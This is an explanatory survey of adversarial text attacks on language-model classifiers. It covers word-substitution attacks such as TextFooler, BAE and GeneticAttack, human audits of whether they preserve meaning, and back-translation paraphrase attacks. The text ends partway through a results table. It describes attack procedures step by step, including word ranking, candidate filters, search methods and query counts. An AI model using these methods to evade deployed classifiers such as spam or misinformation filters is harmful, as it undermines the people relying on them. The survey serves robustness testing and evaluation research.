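# Paraphrase, Back-Translation and Rule-Based Attacks on Language Models, Compared with Word Substitution

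## What it means to fool a language model without changing the meaning

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process language. People use such models to sort film reviews into positive and negative, answer questions about a passage, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and translate. A model can do well on a standard test for any of these tasks and still change its answer when someone rewords the input. An adversarial example is an altered input that makes the model err even though the correct answer has not changed. Researchers call the model under attack the victim model.

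The most common way to produce such inputs is word substitution, which replaces single words with near-synonyms or with words that fit the context. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes word-level attacks as the most prevalent threat to working language systems. A paraphrase attack instead rewrites a phrase or a whole sentence, and may change its structure. Either kind of attack tests a model fairly only if the correct answer stays the same after the rewrite, a condition that is hard to define for text and even harder to check.

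### Why text has no invisible change

Adversarial examples first drew attention in image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a neural network classified correctly and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image encoding. The network then classified the photograph differently, although it looked the same to a human eye. They explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n input values, the weights have average size m, and every value moves by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the total, the total grows by ε × m × n. An image has so many pixels that ε can be too small to see while the total changes a lot.

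Words do not allow this, since no word lies 0.007 of the way from "good" to "fine". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, point out that a reader can perceive every change to a text, and that one replaced word can drastically alter what a document says. They also reject an obvious workaround. Language models represent words as vectors, lists of numbers in which words of similar use lie close together, so an attacker could nudge all the vectors slightly, as with pixels. But each nudge must end at some actual word, and the outcome is a sentence in which every word has changed. (Invisible characters and look-alike letters, which *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests on spam filters, do escape the eye, but they alter the encoding and not the wording.)

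There is also no agreed way to measure how close two sentences are in meaning. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) observes that this is a research field of its own, whereas the distance between two images can be computed from their pixel values.

"No visible change" is only one rule that a tester might impose. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, and sorts attacks by what the attacker may do. Some changes must be undetectable. Others need only preserve the content. For example, viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate odd cropping that hides the stream from a copyright filter, as long as they can watch the fight. In a third group, the input only has to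 look like a real one. Most attacks on text aim to preserve content.

### A goal and four constraints

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, built on that sorting to define adversarial examples for text. Let F be the model, x an input that F handles correctly, and x′ the altered version. A goal function G(F, x′) is true if the attack has achieved its purpose. Constraints C₁(x, x′) to Cₙ(x, x′) are each true if the alteration stays within some limit. The altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the goal function and all the constraints are true. An attack on a classifier may aim for any wrong label (untargeted) or one particular wrong label (targeted). An attack on a translation system may aim to change every word of the output.

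The constraints fall into four families, which Morris and colleagues illustrate with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Semantic constraints require the meaning to stay the same, so "a winter's day" fails. Grammaticality constraints rule out "Shall I compares thee". Overlap constraints limit how much the characters may change, usually by capping edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. A version full of stray symbols and digits, ending in "5umm3r's day", exceeds any reasonable limit. Non-suspicion constraints require that the text not look tampered with. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but fails because a reader who knows the period will suspect it.

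Not every attacker needs all four. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper needs good grammar, but the readers of an illegally copied PDF know it has been altered and do not mind. Whether a sentence looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since one that passes in a child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

### Same meaning and same answer

The semantics constraint is mainly meant to ensure that changing the text doesn't change the correct answer. Preserving the meaning usually achieves this, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. If the task is to classify passages as Modern or Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label, so a classifier that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

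Meaning preservation means that people judge the altered text to have the same meaning as the original. Label preservation means that the correct answer stays the same, which is usually a weaker requirement. For example, changing "the soup was good" to "the bread was good" changes the meaning, but the review is still positive.

How much an edit can alter a text's meaning without changing the correct answer depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) discusses changing "kid" to "girl", which would hardly matter to the sentiment of a review. But the same edit can change the correct answer in natural language inference, where the model must say whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. "A kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. If the model changed its answer to reflect this, a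 tester who counted the change as an error would be marking a correct response wrong.

Some attacks check the label directly. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, adapt a language model to each class of text, such as positive and negative reviews. They discard a new phrase if the model for any other class gives it a higher likelihood than the model for the original class does. This filter allows the content to change as long as the wording remains typical of the original class.

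Translation has no single label to check an edit against, because the correct output depends on the whole meaning of the input. Michel and colleagues therefore ask that an attack preserve meaning in the source sentence and destroy it in the translation. Let s be the similarity of the altered source to the original, from 0 to 1, and let d be the fraction of its original quality score that the translation loses. The attack succeeds if s + d > 1, meaning that it damages the output more than the input. If s is 0.8, for example, the translation must lose more than a fifth of its score.

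### A word substitution attack, step by step

TextFooler, an attack introduced by Jin and colleagues, illustrates the usual procedure. It is a black-box attack, which means the attacker sees only the victim model's outputs, not its weights or gradients. TextFooler needs those outputs to include confidence scores. Each input the attacker sends to the victim is called a query.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for such attacks, uses the short film review "Perfect performance by the actor" as an example. The classifier under attack, built on BERT, a widely used language model that Google released in 2018, rates the review positive with 99% confidence.

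The attack begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn, queries the victim with what remains, and records the loss of confidence in the correct label:

I(w) = P(correct label | full text) − P(correct label | text without w)

If deleting a word flips the label by itself, the attack adds the rise in the wrong label's score to I(w). Scoring the five words here takes five queries. The attack then drops function words such as "by" and "the", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. We assume "perfect" ranks highest because it expresses the praise.

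Next the attack lists up to 50 candidate replacements, the words whose vectors are closest to that of "perfect". It measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 means the same direction) and requires at least 0.7. The vectors come from a procedure that moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. The attack then removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original.

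The attack puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn the old and new sentences into one vector each. It rejects the candidate if the cosine between the vectors is too low, then queries the victim with the new sentences that pass. If any of them flip the label, the attack keeps the one of those with the highest sentence similarity and stops. With "Spotless performance by the actor", the victim now rates the review negative with 100% confidence.

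If no candidate had worked, the attack would have kept the one that lowered the victim's confidence most and moved on to the next word in the ranking. Another of Jin and colleagues' examples, about characters estranged from reality, needed three replacements. "Contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances", and "totally" estranged became "fully" estranged.

Much of TextFooler's effect comes from using a ranking to choose which words to change. On short film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

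### How four attacks differ

Three other attacks often appear alongside TextFooler in this literature. They change where the candidates come from and how the attack searches through combinations of them.

| Attack | Which words it tries first | Source of candidates | Main filters | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Those whose deletion costs most confidence | 50 nearest synonym vectors | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy |
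| GeneticAttack | Random, favouring words with many synonyms | 8 nearest synonym vectors | Fit with context, cap on words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| BERT-Attack | Those whose masking lowers the correct label's score most | BERT's predictions with the word left in place | Antonyms (for sentiment), sentence similarity | Greedy |
| BAE | Those whose deletion costs most confidence | BERT's predictions for a blank | Sentence similarity, part of speech | Greedy |

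A greedy search makes the best change it can find at one word, then moves to the next and never revisits the first. GeneticAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, instead keeps a population of 60 altered versions of the text. In each generation, it scores every version by the victim's confidence in the wrong label. It picks pairs of parents at random, favoring those with higher scores, and builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. It then substitutes one more word in the child. The attack succeeds when a version flips the label and fails if none has done so after 20 generations. It may change at most 20% of the words in a film review, or 25% in an inference example.

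This kind of search is still in use, for example in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026). Beam search, which lies between the two methods, keeps several partly altered texts at once and drops the weakest after each step. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) use it in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*.

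The two BERT-based attacks address a weakness of synonym lists, which offer the same substitutes for a word whatever the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where a list may offer "broke" for "poor". BERT was trained to fill in blanks, so its suggestions fit the surrounding words but may change the meaning. Given "the food was" and a blank, BERT may well suggest "bad" where the original had "good", so BAE then compares the whole sentence before and after the change. BAE can also insert a new word by placing the blank beside an existing one. It has four modes: replace a word, insert one, do either, or do both at the same position.

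Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, address the same difficulty earlier. They mask words only to rank them, and leave the original word visible when generating candidate replacements. They reason that if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", the model has no basis for preferring "cat" to "dog". For rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, the attack tries combinations of replacement pieces and keeps those to which BERT assigns the highest probability.

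### What swapping words cannot reach

These attacks search many versions of a text, but the versions differ little in structure. With three replaceable words and 50 candidates for each, the five-word review above has 51³ = 132,651 versions, counting the original, and all of them have the form "___ ___ by the ___". None begins with the actor, turns the noun phrase into a full sentence (active or passive), or says that nobody could have played the part better. BAE can also insert words, and Fazla and colleagues allow deletions, but the other words keep their order.

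Lei and colleagues also criticize changing single words independently. Their own attack replaces whole phrases but keeps the sentence structure around them. It finds phrases with a grammatical parse, blanks out one that matters to the victim model's prediction, and has a language model fill the gap with a phrase that may be longer or shorter.

A full paraphrase attack can also change the sentence structure, so it can't keep a tight limit on edit distance. Compare "Although the plot drags, the acting is superb" with "The acting is superb, although the plot drags". The two sentences make the same claims in the same eight words, but turning one into the other takes eight word-level edits, as many as replacing every word. Any limit tight enough to restrain a word substitution attack would forbid this harmless reordering. Morris and colleagues accordingly classify general paraphrase attacks as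 aiming for semantics, grammaticality and non-suspicion, but not for a small edit distance.

A cap on edits ensures that most of the original text remains, though it does not guarantee that the meaning does. Morris and colleagues found that word substitutions often change it. A paraphrase attack has no such cap, so preserving the meaning depends entirely on how well the paraphrasing system works and how well someone checks its output.

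### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns into errors. Some papers instead report the victim model's accuracy after the attack, and either figure can be calculated from the other given the original accuracy. For example, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, a loss of 74.5 of the original 86 points, so its success rate was 86.6%.

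Query count, the average number of queries per attacked text, matters because the owner of a deployed model may limit or notice repeated requests. Li and colleagues compared three of the attacks on restaurant and business reviews averaging 157 words. BERT-Attack needed 273 queries per review, TextFooler 743 and GeneticAttack 6,137.

A similarity score automatically estimates how close two texts are in meaning. It is usually the cosine between two sentence vectors, as in TextFooler's filter. Among older measures from translation research, BLEU counts matching runs of words and chrF counts matching runs of characters. These older measures suit word substitution better than paraphrase, because a faithful paraphrase may share little wording with the original.

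Researchers judge the automatic scores against human ratings, but they ask raters different questions. Michel and colleagues used a scale from 0, for completely different meaning or a meaningless sentence, to 5, for equal meaning in two well-formed sentences. Alzantot and colleagues asked people to rate similarity from 1 to 4, with 1 as the most similar. They also had people label the altered reviews as positive or negative, which tests label preservation, not meaning.

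Morris and colleagues object to asking people whether two sentences are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, whatever those words are. They instead ask people to rate how far they agree that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and propose an average of at least 4 as the pass mark.

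## How often word substitution keeps the meaning

Word substitution attacks do not always preserve meaning, although the papers that introduce them usually present the replacements as synonyms and the altered text as equal in meaning to the original. Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum score of 4 out of 5 for preserving meaning, and the two attacks they tested, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, both scored below it. Later audits that used other judges and asked other questions found the same problem, but they differ on how often it invalidates a test.

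### Asking people about the changes

For each attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues randomly selected 100 altered texts that had fooled the model. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw the original and the altered text side by side, with the differing characters highlighted. Ten workers rated each pair on the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning".

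TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, where 3 means "not sure". Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher because it also compares whole sentences. The workers disagreed a good deal, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer on a typical pair.

Some substitutions clearly change the meaning. In a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable", TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's classification changed from negative to positive. In another review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative, as a human reader might well have done.

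LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, also found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors people seldom make. Across 3,115 pairs, for example, the program flagged "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

Morris and colleagues also mixed original short film reviews with ones that TextFooler had altered and asked people to tell them apart. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered reviews and about 19% of the originals, so 43% of the altered reviews passed as real.

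### The price of stricter filters

The obvious way to preserve meaning more often is to raise the similarity thresholds for substitutes. Morris and colleagues did this in TFAdjusted, which uses the same search as TextFooler but accepts fewer substitutions.

The thresholds in TFAdjusted were based on human judgments. Workers saw pairs of words and judged whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on their answers, the minimum cosine between the two word vectors was set at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in the version of TextFooler tested. People then rated 100 examples generated at each of five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99. The threshold chosen was 0.98, where judges on average agreed that the meaning was the same. TFAdjusted also runs the grammar checker LanguageTool on each change and rejects those that add errors.

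On short film reviews, the average meaning rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18, while the attack success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The last three columns of the table give TFAdjusted's success rate with one of its filters switched off.

| Texts | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | No grammar check | No sentence threshold | No word threshold |
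|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 22.9% | 74.6% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack on long film reviews succeeds slightly more often than TextFooler. The grammar check lowers the success rate by about one percentage point or less. The Yelp rating still falls just short of 4, and even with an average of 4.18, some individual examples could still change the meaning. Judges could also tell altered short reviews from genuine ones 58.8% of the time.

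The same experiments show why published success rates are hard to compare. TextFooler's reported rate was higher than GeneticAttack's because TextFooler accepted worse substitutes. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches identical filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with TextFooler's filters and by 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

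Loose filters can also harm adversarial training, which retrains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples from 9,595 training reviews, while TFAdjusted produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Neither set made the model significantly harder to attack.

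### From single swaps to whole attacks

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had workers judge individual word swaps made by TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. For each attack, workers judged 100 swaps, each shown in a short fragment of the text with the changed word highlighted. They rated their agreement that the change preserved the fragment's meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 is "somewhat agree".

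Every attack averaged below 4, the neutral point. TextFooler had the highest average, 3.47, and 24% of its swaps scored above 5. BAE averaged 1.85, with 3% above 5.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid. Let p be the share of swaps that people accept and q(i) the share of successful attacks that change i words. The estimated share of valid attacks is then:

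q(1) × p + q(2) × p² + q(3) × p³ + …

With p at 0.24, an attack has about a 6% chance of being valid if it changes two words and about a 1% chance if it changes three. Averaged over attacks of all lengths, the estimated chance is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. This is the basis for the paper's headline figure that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

That figure is less reliable than the ratings it is based on. The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this overstates how many attacks are valid, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But acceptable swaps may be concentrated in certain texts, such as those whose important words have close synonyms, and then more attacks would be valid than the formula predicts. The samples are also small. BAE's p is based on three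 accepted swaps out of 100.

### Whether the correct answer survives

An attack that changes the meaning of a text may still expose a real error, as long as the correct label stays the same. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested whether attacks preserve the meaning and whether they preserve the correct label. They showed 378 adults film and business reviews of at most 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine word substitution attacks.

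Participants first labelled single reviews as positive or negative. They gave the expected label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered reviews. The 28% of altered reviews that they mislabelled overstates the effect of the alterations, because they also disagreed with the expected label on 11% of the originals. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts and 21.43% of the originals. When they saw both versions together and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), the average rating was 2.11.

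Four of the nine attacks also appear in the study of single swaps, and the two groups of judges ranked them in the same order.

| Attack | Swaps rated above 5 out of 7 (Hauser and colleagues) | Reviews given the expected label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Meaning preserved, out of 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 2.07 |
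| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 1.7 |

TextFooler's results matter most for robustness testing. People did not think the reviews it altered kept their meaning, but they labelled them almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the errors that TextFooler causes on sentiment are therefore probably real errors. BAE's are much more doubtful, because people agreed with the expected label only slightly more often than chance.

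Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, which biases the study toward heavily altered reviews compared with a normal run of an attack. They found that changing more words altered the meaning more but had no effect on whether people gave the expected label.

Even one swap can change the label people give a sentence. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) change a few words of a test sentence to make a similar natural sentence, then replace one word with a listed synonym, such as "film" with "movie". The first step may change the meaning but the synonym swap should not, and they search for sentences in which that swap flips the model's prediction. Annotators labelled the sentiment before and after the swap for 100 successful cases. The swap left their label unchanged 85% of the time in the original test sentences, but only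 71% of the time in the sentences that the search had constructed. Searching for contexts where a model treats two synonyms differently seems to also turn up contexts where people do.

The same paper gives a cruder example of failure, in which BAE changed "bad" to "great" in a review that compared a film to "a bad high school production of grease". The model's switch to "positive" counted as a successful attack, even though that label is correct for the new sentence.

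### Why the replacements go wrong

Problems with keeping the meaning start with the lists of candidate replacements. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined four ways of generating these lists: WordNet, nearest word vectors, and BERT's predictions with the original word either hidden or visible. They used WordNet instead of human judges to decide whether a replacement was a synonym.

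WordNet's synonyms fail mainly because a word has several senses. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to speak well of something, but WordNet also lists "urge" as a synonym, for the sense of advising someone to act. PWWS pools the synonyms of every sense. Of 26,600 replacements it made in news reports, 75.4% belonged to a different sense from the original word and only 20.2% to the right one. A program assigned the senses, and WordNet's distinctions between senses can be too fine for readers to notice, so some of the 75.4% may still read well. However, human raters in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted only 13% of PWWS's swaps.

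Word vectors and BERT tend to produce words used in similar contexts, few of which are synonyms. Among the 30 nearest vectors to a word, Chiang and Lee found on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The other 27 or so were none of these. When the original word was hidden, BERT's 30 suggestions included on average 0.08 synonyms in the right sense, and occasionally an antonym. These counts are probably too low because they rely on WordNet, which does not list every acceptable replacement, but the words in Chiang and Lee's example lists are mostly unrelated to the original.

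The filters then let too many of these candidates through. Word-vector similarity removes antonyms well, but it is only a little better than chance at separating synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence from those that don't. Sentence similarity does not catch even antonyms. The score from the Universal Sentence Encoder mostly reflects how many words two sentences share. When Chiang and Lee replaced words in news reports with antonyms, the score fell about as much as when they used synonyms. When they replaced up to ten words with random common words, the score stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher, and attacks often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower.

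The grammar checker in TFAdjusted, LanguageTool, also misses many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into a wrong form. LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per sentence. A very high word-similarity threshold also favours other forms of the same word, because their vectors are closer to the original than those of many true synonyms. TFAdjusted's substitutions are therefore often wrong verb forms that the checker misses, and its score of zero grammatical errors means only that LanguageTool found none.

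Small changes in meaning can also add up. Hauser and colleagues noticed that TextFooler's sentence filter compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so every change can pass while the text drifts far from the original. When they compared each version with the original instead and kept the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news reports and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Removing the filter from the original attack raised the success rates only to 88.8% and 91.4%, so the filter as first built had almost no effect.

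Finally, the search favours unusual words because it keeps whichever candidate harms the model's prediction most. In the news data, the median word TextFooler removed had appeared 736 times in BERT's training examples for the task, while the median replacement had appeared 18 times. Replacements also tended to be more typical of another class, so a changed prediction may be reasonable given the evidence available to the model.

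### What strict filters throw away

It does not follow that models are as robust as TFAdjusted's low success rates suggest. Similarity scores track human judgement only loosely, so a threshold high enough to exclude most bad swaps also excludes good ones. Hauser and colleagues, who are hardly defenders of these attacks, make this objection to the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98: their own raters accepted many swaps that scored lower. They tried milder settings for TextFooler, with a word threshold of 0.8 and a sentence threshold of 0.9, always measured against the original text. Success was 7.5% on news reports and 11.1% on Yelp reviews. (They used a different sentence encoder, so the sentence thresholds are not directly comparable.)

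The estimate that 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid also doesn't limit how many valid attacks exist. TextFooler stops at its first success, so a method that looks for changes that keep the meaning from the start can find valid attacks that TextFooler misses.

Some successful attacks do keep the meaning. TFAdjusted flipped BERT's classification of a review that begins "Skip the film and buy" by changing "film" to "films". The result is slightly awkward but still clearly negative. In another review, changing "some clever bits" to "some clever traits" flipped the classification from negative to positive. On short film reviews, TFAdjusted still succeeds about one time in ten, and its examples on average pass the human test for meaning.

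Choosing better synonyms may also help preserve meaning. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) keeps the usual ranking of important words but uses a large language model to choose the synonyms. Human judges and GPT-4 both rated its examples well above those of earlier attacks. *PromptRobust* (2023), which alters the instructions given to language models, tuned the settings of each attack to preserve meaning. Five volunteers then accepted at least 85% of the altered instructions. That figure also covers misspellings and other kinds of changes, so it is weak evidence about word substitution alone.

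### How papers of 2025 and 2026 check meaning

Five years after the first audits, researchers still usually check meaning with automatic scores. *DETree* (2025), which tests detectors of machine-written text, swaps in synonyms and discards altered texts with low similarity scores. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes candidates from the same kind of synonym vectors as TextFooler, keeps the one whose sentence vector is closest to the original's, and limits the share of words that may change. These precautions are sensible, but Chiang and Lee's experiments suggest that a text with a high sentence score and few changes can still contain an antonym or a word in the wrong sense.

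*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* likewise reports a sentence-similarity score and no human ratings. Its attack averages 0.84 against BERT on short film reviews and BAE averages 0.85, yet in the printed examples BAE replaces "powerful" with "short" in a description of a piece of film-making. The researchers note that another attack changed a fact by moving an event from Wednesday to Thursday, and that all the attacks tend to swap proper names, such as one Australian city for another. They suggest protecting names in future work.

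Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, limit how far a text may depart from the original but report only success rates, with no similarity score or human ratings. Their attack succeeds against BERT on 99.1% of long film reviews. In one of their news examples, an employers' "organisation" becomes "organisms", and BERT changes its label for the story from business to science and technology. Their shortest example keeps its meaning better: "wonderful" becomes "extraordinaire", which is odd English but still praise.

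*WADBERT* (2026) tests word substitution against a detector of malicious web requests. Requests altered by BERT-Attack score 0.92 and 0.97 for similarity on the paper's two datasets, but the paper warns that such scores do not guarantee that a request is still valid or still an attack.

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), another study of detectors of machine-written text, had three human annotators examine 300 pairs and reports that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and "topically faithful". But a text can stay on topic while reversing its claim, and the sample mixes word swaps with many other kinds of attack.

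The older attacks are still used for comparison. *destroR* (2025), which tests models for Bangla, calls TextFooler and BAE standard baselines. Zhu and colleagues argue that word-level attacks best balance success with preserving meaning, and that rewriting whole sentences succeeds less often and preserves meaning poorly. They test their own defence against four attacks, including TFAdjusted.

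## Paraphrases made by translating out and back

Back-translation paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language, called the pivot language, and then back. The result rarely matches the original wording exactly, so it is often a new sentence with much the same meaning. Unlike a synonym list, a translation system uses the whole sentence to select each word, and unlike BERT, it has been trained on pairs of texts that mean the same thing.

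The idea is older than neural translation. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) describes how Duboue and Chu-Carroll paraphrased questions this way in 2006. They could get several paraphrases of one question by changing the translation systems or the pivot language, and filtered the results with a classifier. It compared the wording and length of the original question and its paraphrase, and checked whether both asked for the same type of answer, such as a person's name. Training data is also easy to find because translated texts are widely available, while collections of ready-made paraphrases are scarce and mostly cover narrow domains, as Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) note in *Principled Paraphrase Generation with Parallel Corpora*.

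### Why one translation is not enough

In the simplest version of the method, the final sentence depends only on the pivot sentence, so any detail the pivot leaves out is lost. Ormazabal and colleagues give the example of "He will go to school", which can correctly be translated into Spanish as "Irá a la escuela". The Spanish sentence has no pronoun, so a system translating it back could produce "She will go to school".

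They also work out which paraphrases the method favours. Let x be the original sentence, x′ a paraphrase and y a possible translation. The probability of getting x′ from x is a sum over all translations:

P(x′|x) = Σ P(y|x) × P(x′|y)

By Bayes' rule, this can be split into two factors:

P(x′|x) = P(x′) × M(x, x′), where M(x, x′) = Σ P(y|x) × P(y|x′) / P(y)

P(x′) is the probability of the paraphrase as a sentence, regardless of the original. M is high when the two sentences share probable translations, but a single shared translation can dominate the sum. If both English sentences usually become "Irá", the translations that include the pronoun, "Él irá" and "Ella irá", hardly affect M, even though they would distinguish the boy from the girl.

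Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017), in *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, reduce the loss by using many pivot sentences at once. Their system takes the most probable translations of the original, in up to three languages, and builds one English sentence from all of them. To choose each word, it calculates the probability of every possible next word from each pivot sentence, then averages the results, giving more weight to the more probable translations. A bad translation then does less harm because the others can offset it.

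To test this, they compared the model's probabilities with human ratings of 26,455 pairs of words and phrases. With one pivot sentence per language, the correlation was between 0.29 and 0.34, depending on the languages. With up to 200 pivot sentences, it was between 0.46 and 0.53. Adding languages helped much less. Czech alone reached 0.52, and the best combination, German and Czech, reached 0.53.

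### Semantically equivalent adversaries

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, turned this paraphrasing model into an attack. It produces semantically equivalent adversaries (SEAs), which are rewrites that keep a sentence's meaning but change the victim model's answer. The attack needs only the victim's answers, not the confidence scores that TextFooler relies on.

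They trained systems to translate between English and Portuguese on two million sentence pairs, and between English and French on one million. The attack translates the original sentence into both pivot languages. It then translates back using a beam search over partly written sentences, combining the probabilities from the two languages at each step, to produce a list of paraphrases. The attack sends these to the victim model until the answer changes or the remaining paraphrases score too low on similarity to the original.

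One of their victims answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. Asked "What color is the tray?" about one picture, it correctly answered "Pink". It changed its answer to "Green" for each of four paraphrases, listed here from the highest similarity score to the lowest:

- "What colour is the tray?"
- "Which color is the tray?"
- "What color is it?"
- "How color is tray?"

Ribeiro and colleagues consider the first two equivalent to the original and the third close enough to be useful. The fourth is ungrammatical.

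The probability that the translation systems turn x into x′, P(x′|x), can't be used to compare similarity across sentences, because the probabilities of all possible paraphrases of a sentence add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sentence A has many equally good wordings, and the system gives both the original wording and a perfect paraphrase a probability of 0.04. Sentence B has one natural wording, with a probability of 0.60, and a clumsy paraphrase with 0.06. Any threshold low enough to accept the perfect paraphrase would also accept the clumsy one.

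Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

In the invented example, the score is 0.04 / 0.04 = 1 for the perfect paraphrase and 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1 for the clumsy one, so any threshold between these scores would separate them. The minimum caps the score at 1 if a paraphrase is more probable than the original wording.

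To set the real threshold, they had crowd workers judge whether candidate rewrites were equivalent to the originals, and chose the score that best separated equivalent rewrites from the others. This threshold, 0.0008, admits a paraphrase up to 1,250 times less probable than the original wording. It is stricter than this ratio suggests, because the probability of a sentence is a product over its words. Replacing three words with ones a tenth as probable lowers the score to 0.001, just above the threshold.

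### People against the automatic search

Ribeiro and colleagues then compared SEAs with people's own attempts to fool the same models, using 100 correctly answered questions about pictures and 100 correctly classified sentences from film reviews. Three workers tried to rewrite each question or sentence. They had ten attempts, saw at once whether the model's answer had changed, and then chose the successful rewrite closest in meaning to the original. For the automatic method, the researchers used its highest-scoring adversary. In a third condition, workers picked the closest of the five highest-scoring adversaries instead of writing their own.

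At least ten other workers rated each result from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning). A rewrite succeeded if it changed the model's answer and its median rating was at least 4. The table gives the number of comparisons, out of 300 in each column.

| Which rewrites succeeded | Pictures: own attempt v. top-scoring SEA | Pictures: own attempt v. choice from five | Reviews: own attempt v. top-scoring SEA | Reviews: own attempt v. choice from five |
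|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 54 | 63 | 31 | 36 |
| Only the workers' own attempt | 47 | 38 | 45 | 40 |
| Only the SEA | 54 | 72 | 47 | 63 |
| Neither | 145 | 127 | 177 | 161 |

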